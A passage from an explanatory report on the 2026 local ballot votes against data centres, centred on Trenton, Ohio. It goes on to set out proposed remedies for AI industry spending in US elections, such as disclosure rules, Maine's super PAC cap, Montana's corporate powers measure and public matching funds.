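| Ban large ones, or nearly all | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Stop building for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Add zoning rules, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
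| Advisory question supporting them | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezone land, permit building or uphold a deal | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Nine Ohio communities passed measures with a 25-megawatt limit, roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 American homes. The limit allows a small data centre but excludes the "hyperscale" sites that AI companies want. The advisory questions have no legal force. Grove City, Ohio, chose to require a public vote on, rather than ban, any development using more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

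These places were not a random sample of American towns, because citizens' petitions produced more than half of the measures, and people rarely organise petitions where there is no opposition. But officials also lost votes they had called themselves. The leaders of Wilmington, Ohio, asked voters to rezone four parcels of land for data centres, and about 80 per cent voted against each, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

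National polls also suggest these towns were fairly typical. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Gallup's earlier figure for all adults was 70 per cent. In Ohio, 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban on new building in an October poll by Bowling Green State University (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

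Public opinion has probably hardened against data centres. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. The NBC poll asked a different question, but at most 24 per cent of the voters in it could have held that view.

### How Trenton, Ohio, got its vote

Trenton, a city of about 15,000 people in the south-west of the state, changed its zoning rules in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. Prologis, a property developer, then planned a 250-megawatt data centre on 141 acres of former farmland. The city's planning commission approved the site plan in about ten minutes, according to WCPO's *Trenton Planning Commission approves data center site plan in 10-minute meeting*.

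Residents complained about noise, water use and the environment. Some formed a group called Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance. One of its leaders, Barry Blankenship, said elected officials seemed to be ignoring the protections residents had asked for. In July 2026 the group submitted 464 signatures for a city charter amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts.

The board of elections found 336 of the signatures valid. The charter required signatures from 10 per cent of the city's "electors", and WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) explains that the number needed depended on what that word meant. The council said the group needed 820 signatures, based on Trenton's 8,197 registered voters. If "electors" meant only the 1,277 people who had voted in the last city election, about 16 per cent of those registered, the group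 needed 128.

The council rejected the petition in August, and the residents went to the Ohio Supreme Court. A company building the Prologis data centre joined the case on the council's side. The court ruled that the council had disregarded the law and that, under the state constitution, the number of signatures required depends on how many people actually voted (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). Low turnout in 2025 therefore made it much easier to force a vote in 2026.

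The measure passed by 80 to 20 per cent. It blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data centre, as Nissley (2026) reports in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*. Its effect on the Prologis site is less clear. Blankenship said in July that the amendment would not stop that project, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026).

Prologis sued the city anyway on 12 November. It argues that a developer who has valid permits and has already spent heavily on construction has a right to finish, whatever voters decide later (Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). A week later the residents asked to join the case, saying that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*).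 They have reason to worry, because the city is now defending an amendment it tried to keep off the ballot, against a project it had approved. Construction was still under way in mid-November.

### Petitions, recalls and a statewide campaign

Trenton's limit came from a statewide group, Conserve Ohio, which wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Putting the amendment on the ballot requires about 413,000 valid signatures. By June the group had collected 76,626, and it postponed the attempt until 2027 (Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026)). A town petition could succeed with a few hundred signatures, so local measures were a practical way to get a vote sooner.

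The local and state campaigns shared people as well as wording. Nicole Nawman, who started the city petition in Urbana, was also Conserve Ohio's lead organiser for the county. WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026) notes that only another public vote could reverse the Urbana amendment, which matters to people who don't trust their council.

In Piqua, voters banned data centres by about two to one. They also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a $1 billion Meta data centre the previous November. Fairshake and Leading the Future spent millions trying to convince politicians that opposing an industry could end their careers. At far less expense, Piqua's voters gave local officials reason to fear that supporting one could also end their careers.

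The movement extended beyond Ohio, and some votes took place before November. In April, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval of large tax-financing districts, which can support data centres (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)). Ballotpedia counted six local votes on data centres in 2026 before 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won all six.

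### Jobs, tax revenue and electricity bills

Supporters say data centres bring investment and tax revenue to places that badly need both. Prologis promised Trenton 140 jobs and agreed to pay $1 million to two local school systems. It had already paid about $2.5 million to the city's waterworks. In return, the city granted a 15-year tax abatement (WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026)).

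This was not obviously a good bargain for residents. The school money is a one-time payment of about $67 per resident, and the 140 jobs come to roughly one per acre. But other places have done much better. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied as much as 31 per cent of local revenue in one of the state's established markets. Because data centres bring few new pupils or commuters, most of that money is available for other things.

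The same commission found that data centres were paying their share of electricity costs at the time, but that their growth would probably make power more expensive for everyone, because utilities would have to build new plants and lines. It estimated that a typical household served by the state's largest utility could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040. Regulators can reduce this increase by charging data centres more, which would address the complaint about bills without a ban.

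People in Trenton can use ChatGPT wherever the computers are, so each town has a reason to want them somewhere else, a problem no town can solve alone. If every organised town refuses, developers will look for places with weaker opposition or less reason to be selective. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity, so the effect on the industry could be large.

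### Candidates who campaigned against data centres

Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign in Ohio and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", but he has gone quiet about cryptocurrency. Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, spent heavily in Ohio, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). But most Ohioans wanted a pause in data centre construction, and few felt as strongly about cryptocurrency rules, so Brown could expect to gain votes by attacking data centres.

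In Texas, Gina Hinojosa blamed Governor Greg Abbott for the speed of the data centre build-out and promised a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. James Talarico, running for the Senate, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed politicians closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

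Republican governors also responded to the opposition. On 21 September, six weeks before he lost, Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, asked officials to stop considering new tax exemptions for data centres (WHIO-TV's *‘We’ve been ignored;’ Community gathers for another protest against data center plans*). Abbott's decision suggests that he thought the issue was hurting him. It also makes his defeat harder to interpret, because Texans who wanted a pause had already got one from him.

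Georgia may offer clearer evidence. Its Public Service Commission regulates electricity rates, so its candidates have to answer for power bills in a way that senators do not. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025 and a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. But the party's good year could still explain some of the result.

### Sanders, Hawley and the two kinds of populism

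Populists on the left and right tell voters that a small elite has taken power from ordinary people. They agree that technology billionaires belong to that elite, but agree on little else about it.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, began holding "Fighting Oligarchy" rallies in February 2025, while Musk was running DOGE. He argued that a few billionaires controlled both the economy and the government. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, so that democracy could catch up with the technology and workers could share in its benefits. He sees data centres and super PACs as parts of the same problem because the people who own the data centres also fund the super PACs.

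Others on the left became involved because of pollution. Mahoney traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the emissions from Musk's xAI site. They mainly demanded a say in what companies build near their homes. Angela Huffman, a farmer near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, who runs the watchdog group Farm Action, became concerned about the loss of farmland. People with these different concerns can vote for the same ban.

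On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri compared the technology companies to the monopolies of the late nineteenth century in *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021). He has since criticised the spread of data centres and the higher electricity rates they could bring, although the Trump administration wants more data centres built. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has attacked Musk and the other technology billionaires around the president. Right-wing populists also accuse the companies of censoring conservatives, harming children and replacing American workers.

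The two sides can cooperate on specific laws. Both opposed the federal ban on state AI laws, and Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. But the two sides disagree over what to do about billionaires' fortunes. Sanders supported California's Proposition 40. A bill Hawley proposed in 2023 would have stopped publicly traded companies from paying for election advertising but left Musk free to spend his own money. Many populist Republicans also remain loyal to Trump, whom Sanders regards as the billionaires' ally.

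An alliance like this can block proposals more easily than it can pass new policies, because its members can agree to reject a data centre or protect a state law without agreeing on an alternative. A wealth tax or a new federal regulator would need votes from people who disagree about the role of government.

### Why people voted as they did

Support for the Democrats cannot explain the local results. Trump won Butler County, which contains Trenton, by more than 20 points in 2024. If 60 per cent of the people who voted on Trenton's measure were Republicans, at least two-thirds of those Republicans must have voted yes for it to reach 80 per cent, even if everyone else voted yes.

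Before the vote, people complained mostly about costs and their surroundings. Trenton's residents talked about noise and water. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Many also resented officials for deciding without them, which would help explain why Grove City's voters wanted the right to approve projects case by case and why Piqua's voters removed their commissioners.

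Fear for jobs and dislike of billionaires may have added to the opposition, though it is hard to say how much. An accountant in Trenton might vote to ban a local data centre for the satisfaction of opposing AI, even though the ban would not protect the accountant's job from automation. Most Americans also lack confidence in technology leaders. But California voters rejected a tax on billionaires on the same day that one community in the state banned data centres. The two electorates were different and the tax raised other worries, but the results at least show that hostility to data centres need not produce hostility to billionaires.

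The results of the elections for Congress and governor are harder to attribute to opposition to AI. By 5 November Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, with increases in 54 chambers across 33 states, and Republicans had not gained in any chamber. A swing that broad probably had national causes, such as high prices, the war with Iran and the president's unpopularity. Even in South Carolina, where Democrats attacked "Data Center Darline", the swing was nearly as large as the winning margin.

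Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the data centre revolt one of the top issues of the election. The NBC exit poll seems to support him, since 56 per cent of voters rated AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But AI came only 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose Research survey, which ranked the issues against one another.

Surveys can show how opinion on data centres differs by party, age or place, and which issues voters put first. But the 56 per cent figure does not measure how many votes the issue of AI changed, because it includes people who would have voted the same way regardless. Suppose that, of every 100 voters, 56 call AI a major factor and 34 of those vote Democratic. If 32 of the 34 also voted Democratic in 2024, the Democrats gained at most two votes because of the issue, though that could still decide a close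 race.

The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing a job to a chatbot would have given the same answer. The cost of living is just as hard to separate from these issues, because electricity is one of the prices people were angry about. In Michigan, the successful Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, deliberately linked data centres to the cost of living, and his supporters may not have thought of them as two issues.

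Ohio is an unusually good place to study the issue further, because Brown ran for the Senate there in both 2024 and 2026. Researchers could compare the rise in his vote in precincts near proposed data centres with that in similar precincts elsewhere. If he gained seven points near the sites and five elsewhere, the extra two would probably reflect local opposition. The comparison would miss voters who lived far from any site but worried about their bills, so it would give only a minimum estimate of the issue's effect.

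## Proposed limits on political money and how they would work

Voters can stop a data centre with one local ballot measure, but they have much less power over political money, because the Supreme Court treats most of it as protected speech. Even so, on 3 November, 65 per cent of Montana voters backed a measure to bar corporations from spending on elections. Two years earlier, nearly 75 per cent of Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs. A judge has blocked Maine's limit, and opponents have sued to block Montana's measure.

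*NRSC v. FEC*, the June 2026 ruling on coordinated party spending, shows how tightly the courts restrict laws that limit political money. According to the FEC, the Court thought three other rules already did enough to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption, the only kind the government may target: the limits on gifts to candidates, the rule that money passed through a party to a candidate counts towards those limits, and public disclosure. After this ruling, disclosure is probably the remedy most likely to survive a court challenge, and new caps on giving are among the least likely.

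### Naming the original donor and the final payee

The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend more than $10,000 on an election, including dark money groups, name everyone who gave them more than $10,000. Democrats in Congress have introduced it repeatedly since 2010. In 2022 it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

Arizona voters passed a stricter law that year. If an investor gives $10 million to one nonprofit, and that nonprofit gives $5 million to a second one that buys advertising, federal filings might show only the second nonprofit. In an Arizona state election, the first nonprofit has to tell the second where the money came from, so that the public report can name the investor. Groups must also notify donors before using their money for campaign advertising, and donors have 21 days to refuse.

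A federal version could reveal who supplied the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to its super PACs. It might not list Anthropic, because the company forbids the use of its gifts in elections.

Disclosing payees would take a separate rule. California requires committees to report payments of $500 or more that their consultants make to other firms on their behalf. A similar federal rule would have shown whom, if anyone, Lantern and Summit Ridge paid.

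Some evidence suggests that disclosure affects voters. In an experiment published in 2013, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that people who learned who had funded an attack advertisement were more supportive of its target. But disclosure rules would not affect Musk's largest gifts, which were already public.

The main objection to disclosure is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. For this reason, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. Eight justices upheld disclosure in *Citizens United*, but in 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. *Federal Judge Blocks Maine's New Limits on Super PAC Contributions* (Palanza, 2025) reports that the judge also found fault with Maine's disclosure rule, which covered every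 contributor, however small the gift. A law that named only people who gave $10,000 or more would be easier to defend, because few of them are vulnerable in the way the NAACP's members were.

### Coordination rules and the FEC

The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules to make outside spending as independent as the Supreme Court assumes it is. The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2021 and Senate Republicans blocked, would have treated a super PAC's advertising as a contribution to the candidate if the candidate had helped it raise money or the candidate's former advisers ran it. Congress could also reverse the FEC's 2024 opinion on canvassing, which let Trump's campaign share its plans with America PAC.

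These rules would hardly affect Leading the Future, which can choose candidates by reading their public statements. They could also restrict ordinary political activity. If a civil rights group discussed a bill with a senator in March, a badly written rule might make the group's October advertisement about the bill an illegal contribution.

The courts have allowed limits on coordinated spending by outside groups since *Buckley*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that *NRSC v. FEC* did not change this for super PACs. Covington, another law firm, expects the ruling to shift spending power towards the national parties (*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v Federal Election Commission*, 2026).

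Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) predicts more use of joint fundraising committees, which divide one large cheque among a candidate and several party committees. A donor could give $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each of 50 state parties, or $551,300 in total. The parties can now consult the candidate on how to spend their shares. But Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans each gave the super PAC Leading the Future more than 20 times that total in 2025, so super PACs remain far more useful to the largest donors.

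Any of these rules needs an agency to enforce it. On 1 December, a Senate committee voted along party lines to approve Trump's two nominees to the Federal Election Commission, the Republican lawyers Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). They would bring the commission to four members. Every decision needs four votes, so any one member could block a case.

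The For the People Act would have created a five-member commission, with no more than two members from either party. This would have prevented ties, but opponents feared that the supposedly independent fifth member would side with the president who appointed them.

If the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court to declare the delay unlawful. If the FEC still does nothing, the complainant can sue the alleged violator. This process takes years, so it cannot stop a violation before an election.

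### Maine's $5,000 limit on gifts to super PACs

Maine's law stops anyone from giving a political committee more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures. It applies only to candidates for state and local office, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, so it could not have affected the AI industry's spending on congressional races. A national version would have cut Musk's $216 million for America PAC to $5,000 a year. But Musk could still have spent the money on advertisements himself, because *Buckley* protects a person's own independent spending.

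In July 2025 Judge Karen Wolf blocked the law, following *SpeechNow*. The state and Equal Citizens, the group that helped write the law, appealed to the First Circuit, which had never ruled on limits of this kind. They argue that a gift to a super PAC can corrupt a politician even if the super PAC's spending cannot, because a senator might promise a donor a favour in return.

One case gives this some support. In 2015 prosecutors accused Senator Robert Menendez of doing favours for a doctor who had given $600,000 to a super PAC. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted both men on the charges involving political gifts because the evidence did not show a bargain. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges. But the judge had ruled before the trial that a gift to a super PAC could be a bribe.

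At the hearing on 29 July 2026, the judges took this argument seriously. CommonWealth Beacon's *Appeals court judges seem open to Maine limits on super PAC contributions* reports that Judge Seth Aframe suggested a candidate "might do something to get" a friendly super PAC "well funded". The lawyer for the two conservative PACs that sued replied that money outside a candidate's control buys only "influence and access", which the Constitution protects.

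The PACs' lawyer also relied on Justice Brett Kavanaugh's statement, in the majority opinion in *NRSC v. FEC*, that super PACs have a First Amendment right "to receive and spend unlimited money". Larry Lessig, the Harvard law professor who leads Equal Citizens, says Kavanaugh ignored the distinction between giving money and spending it. The statement does not settle whether Maine can limit gifts to super PACs, because the case was not about such gifts. But six justices signed the opinion, which is a bad sign for Maine.

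Davis expected the decision to take months (*Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs*, 2026). If the First Circuit upholds the limit, it will contradict the other appeals courts that have ruled on the question, and the Supreme Court will probably take the case. If Maine loses, the Supreme Court can decline to hear it. Lessig's group therefore needs to win the appeal and then persuade a Supreme Court that has just loosened the rules again.

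### Montana, Hawaii and the powers of corporations

In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate political spending because it conflicted with *Citizens United*. The new measure, Initiative 194, is meant to have the same effect as the ban, but through corporate law.

A corporation exists because a state grants it legal powers, such as owning property and signing contracts. Montana's plan would withdraw all of those powers and grant back only the ones needed for business, which do not include political spending. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) argues that this would end dark money in the state's politics, because the nonprofits that handle it are corporations too. Companies from other states would have to follow the same rule in Montana. Ballotpedia notes that violators would lose their privileges to do business there.

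Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, developed the legal theory. He says no court has held that a state must give corporations the power to spend on politics. Opponents think the theory only relabels speech. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) objects that a similar law in Hawaii turns speech into a "power" the state can revoke.

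That objection is hard to answer. If a state could avoid the First Amendment by redefining corporate powers, it could also deny companies the power to criticise the governor. *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* (Winger, 2026) reports that the measure exempts news corporations, but the exemption is part of the measure itself, so a legislature could remove it. The measure also covers elections to Congress, where federal campaign law overrides state law.

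Montana's Supreme Court accepted in April that changing a corporation's powers differs from restricting its rights. The court was deciding only whether the measure covered too many subjects for one ballot question and did not rule on free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* also reports that the plan failed to advance this year in 13 of the 14 states where legislators introduced it.

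The measure takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. The Montana Republican Party and several conservative nonprofits sued on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to Mabie's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The party says it relies on corporate gifts for its independent expenditures. Hawaii's law faces two federal lawsuits, one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026) reports that some liberals also oppose it.

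If every state had adopted Montana's rule and the courts had upheld it, Meta could not have given $65 million to its super PACs. But Musk, Brin, the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz could still have spent their own money, because the rule leaves "real people" free to do so.

### A constitutional amendment

A constitutional amendment could overrule both *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. The best-known proposal, the Democracy for All Amendment, would let Congress and the states set "reasonable" limits on raising and spending campaign money, and treat corporations differently from people. An amendment is the only remedy here that could lead to a limit on what Musk spends by himself, though Congress would still have to pass that limit.

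A constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. In 2014 a version got 54 votes in the Senate, all from Democrats and their allies, but it would have needed 67 if every senator had voted. Democrats won both houses in 2026, but with far fewer than two-thirds of the seats.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which often sides with liberals, opposed the 2014 version because it would have let politicians decide how much criticism of themselves was reasonable. Supporters can reply that courts would review the limits, as they do in Canada and Britain, and that campaign spending limits have not ended political debate in those countries.

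### Public money for small donations

Public matching is meant to make small donors more useful to candidates instead of restricting large ones. New York State first used its system in the 2024 legislative elections. When a district resident gave to a candidate, the state added $12 per dollar for the first $50, $9 per dollar for the next $100 and $8 per dollar for the next $100. A $250 gift brought the candidate another $2,300 in matching funds. Ten residents giving $250 each brought in $25,500 including the match, so a candidate had a good reason to spend an evening with them instead of with one rich donor.

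New York City has matched small donations since the late 1980s. *Donor Diversity Through Public Matching Funds* (2012), by Elisabeth Genn, Michael Malbin and colleagues, compared the city's council elections with elections for the state assembly, which did not have matching at the time. Almost 90 per cent of the city's neighbourhoods, measured by small census areas, had at least one small donor to a council candidate in 2009, while only about 30 per cent had one to an assembly candidate in 2010. This is a good comparison because the same people lived in those neighbourhoods, but the council may have had more competitive races, which attract donors even without matching.

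Public matching funds do not stop outside spending. A super PAC supporting Andrew Cuomo raised about $25 million for the 2025 mayoral primary, but Zohran Mamdani, who used matching funds, won. His victory shows that a candidate with public funding can beat one with much richer supporters, though a single race can't establish that the matching funds made the difference.

Alex Bores's 2026 race was for a seat in Congress, so neither New York system applied. Congress would have to fund a national system, and many taxpayers object to funding candidates they dislike. Fraud is another problem, because a false small donation can bring in much more public money. Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, worries that small donors prefer more extreme candidates.

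Public funding is lawful if candidates can refuse it, but in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down part of Arizona's system because it gave candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups spent more (OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026)). A New York candidate therefore cannot automatically receive more public money when Leading the Future spends against them. Maine gives public grants to qualifying candidates, and The Nation (2025) reports that supporters are struggling to keep the system viable as campaigns become more expensive.

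### Conflicts of interest, media ownership and antitrust

Campaign finance law would not have stopped Musk from joining the government. Congress could require temporary officials with large business interests to publish their financial disclosures and either sell holdings or stay out of decisions that affect their companies. It could also require the White House to publish every waiver with its reasons. Free speech is not a serious obstacle to such rules. The main objection is that experts might refuse to serve if they had to sell their shares. Enforcement would depend on a Justice Department that answers to the president. These rules would not cover Huang, who could advise Trump over dinner without holding a government job.

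Media ownership rules could prevent one family from controlling too many news organisations. The FCC once barred a company from owning a newspaper and a television station in the same area, but it dropped the rule in 2017. Its remaining ownership limits apply mainly to broadcasters, so they do not cover X. Antitrust law can block a merger that reduces competition, but it does not directly protect variety of opinion. Britain has a separate test that lets ministers intervene in media mergers to protect a range of viewpoints.

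Such a test could be dangerous in the United States. Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit while it was waiting for his administration to approve a merger, and wider powers over media deals would give a president more chances to apply that kind of pressure. Ownership rules also don't stop an owner from choosing an editor or changing a chatbot's instructions. A law dictating how X ranks political posts would probably violate the First Amendment.

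### Pledges and spending trackers

Candidates and voters can take some steps without a new law. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign asks politicians to pledge to refuse support from Leading the Future. More than 50 organisations back it, and signatories include Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan. The pledge does not mention Public First, the rival AI network, so a candidate could keep it while benefiting from millions spent by that group. Anyone who objects to AI companies' political power in general would want the pledge to cover both.

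Candidates cannot legally control independent expenditures, so refusing them is mostly symbolic. That is why Action Network's *No AI money in politics* also asks politicians to condemn the super PAC publicly. The 2012 Massachusetts Senate race offers a stronger model. Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate's campaign would give half the ad's cost to a charity the other chose. Outside groups mostly stayed off television, because helping a candidate would cost that candidate money. But such an agreement requires both candidates to sign, and the one who expects more outside help has little reason to do so.

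At least 100 members of the next Congress have promised to refuse money from corporate PACs, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). These are conventional PACs, which can give a candidate only $5,000 per election. The promise does not stop a super PAC from spending $5 million to support the same candidate.

The progressive group Demand Progress runs AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show voters where Leading the Future has spent money. At its launch, the site listed 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates, according to Common Dreams. It can help voters connect Leading the Future to advertisements about immigration or jobs that do not mention AI. The site does not track Public First, but Molly White's tracker covers both networks. No tracker based on FEC filings can identify donors who gave through a dark money group.

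Another option is for opponents of AI-backed candidates to spend money of their own. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the Guardrails Alliance spent the last weeks of the campaign opposing such candidates in both parties. The group has far less money than its opponents, and if it raised more, it too would depend on rich donors.

### The case against new limits

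Limits on organisations can hurt ordinary people more than billionaires. Musk can buy an advertisement by himself, but a thousand nurses need a union or an association to buy one for them. Montana's rule applies to unions and environmental groups as well as to Meta. A law that stopped the nurses' union from spending but left Musk free to spend would hardly advance political equality.

Limits might also protect the incumbents who write them, though most evidence on gifts to candidates suggests the opposite. *Competition Policy for Elections* (2006), a study of state legislative elections by Thomas Stratmann and Francisco Aparicio-Castillo, found that contribution limits made races closer, probably because incumbents attract more large gifts. Limits on outside groups could have a different effect. Supporters spent millions on Bores, a little-known state legislator who could not have raised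 as much under a $5,000 cap.

If Congress capped gifts to super PACs, donors might also move their money somewhere less visible. They could pay for issue ads through nonprofits or buy a media company. This is a good reason to combine a cap with disclosure, though no law covers every route. Some donors might instead spend less, since buying ads on their own takes more effort and attracts more blame.

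Finally, opponents of limits can argue that the problem may correct itself if voters punish candidates for taking AI money. In 2026, Musk's side lost the Texas Senate race, and AI super PACs backed losing candidates in most of their close contests. Sledge quotes a researcher at Public Citizen who thinks the companies underestimated public hostility.

But the industry was unusually unpopular, and Republicans were having a terrible year. Research covering more elections is less reassuring. Before 2010 about half the states banned corporate spending on their elections, and *Citizens United* removed those bans. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared states with and without bans and estimated that ending the bans raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. Raymond La Raja and Brian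 Schaffner, who studied the bans over a much longer period, found little effect on who won. Voters can resist political money some of the time, but defeats in one election do not show that they will keep doing so, or that the money bought no access.

### Which channel each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Channel it addresses | What it misses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming original donors | Dark money | Gifts made openly | Usually lawful for large gifts; no federal law |
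| Naming final payees | Hidden suppliers and possible coordination | The size of donations | California has a rule; no federal equivalent |
| Stricter coordination rules | Super PACs close to a candidate | Networks that choose candidates alone | Lawful in principle; enforcement weak |
| $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs | Large pooled donations | A billionaire's own advertising | Blocked in Maine and under appeal |
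| Withdrawing corporations' power to spend | Company and nonprofit money | Billionaires' personal money | Passed in Montana and Hawaii; lawsuits in both |
| Constitutional amendment | All election spending | Lobbying, government posts and media ownership | Far short of the votes needed |
| Matching small donations | Candidates' dependence on rich donors | Outside spending | Lawful if voluntary; in use in New York |
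| Conflict-of-interest rules | Government appointments | Informal access to the president | Congress could pass them |
| Media ownership and antitrust rules | Control of several news outlets | An owner's editorial choices | Existing rules are narrow |
| Candidates' pledges | Super PAC support | Spending that candidates cannot stop | Voluntary |
| Spending trackers | Advertising that hides the donor's aims | Donors behind dark money groups | Already available |
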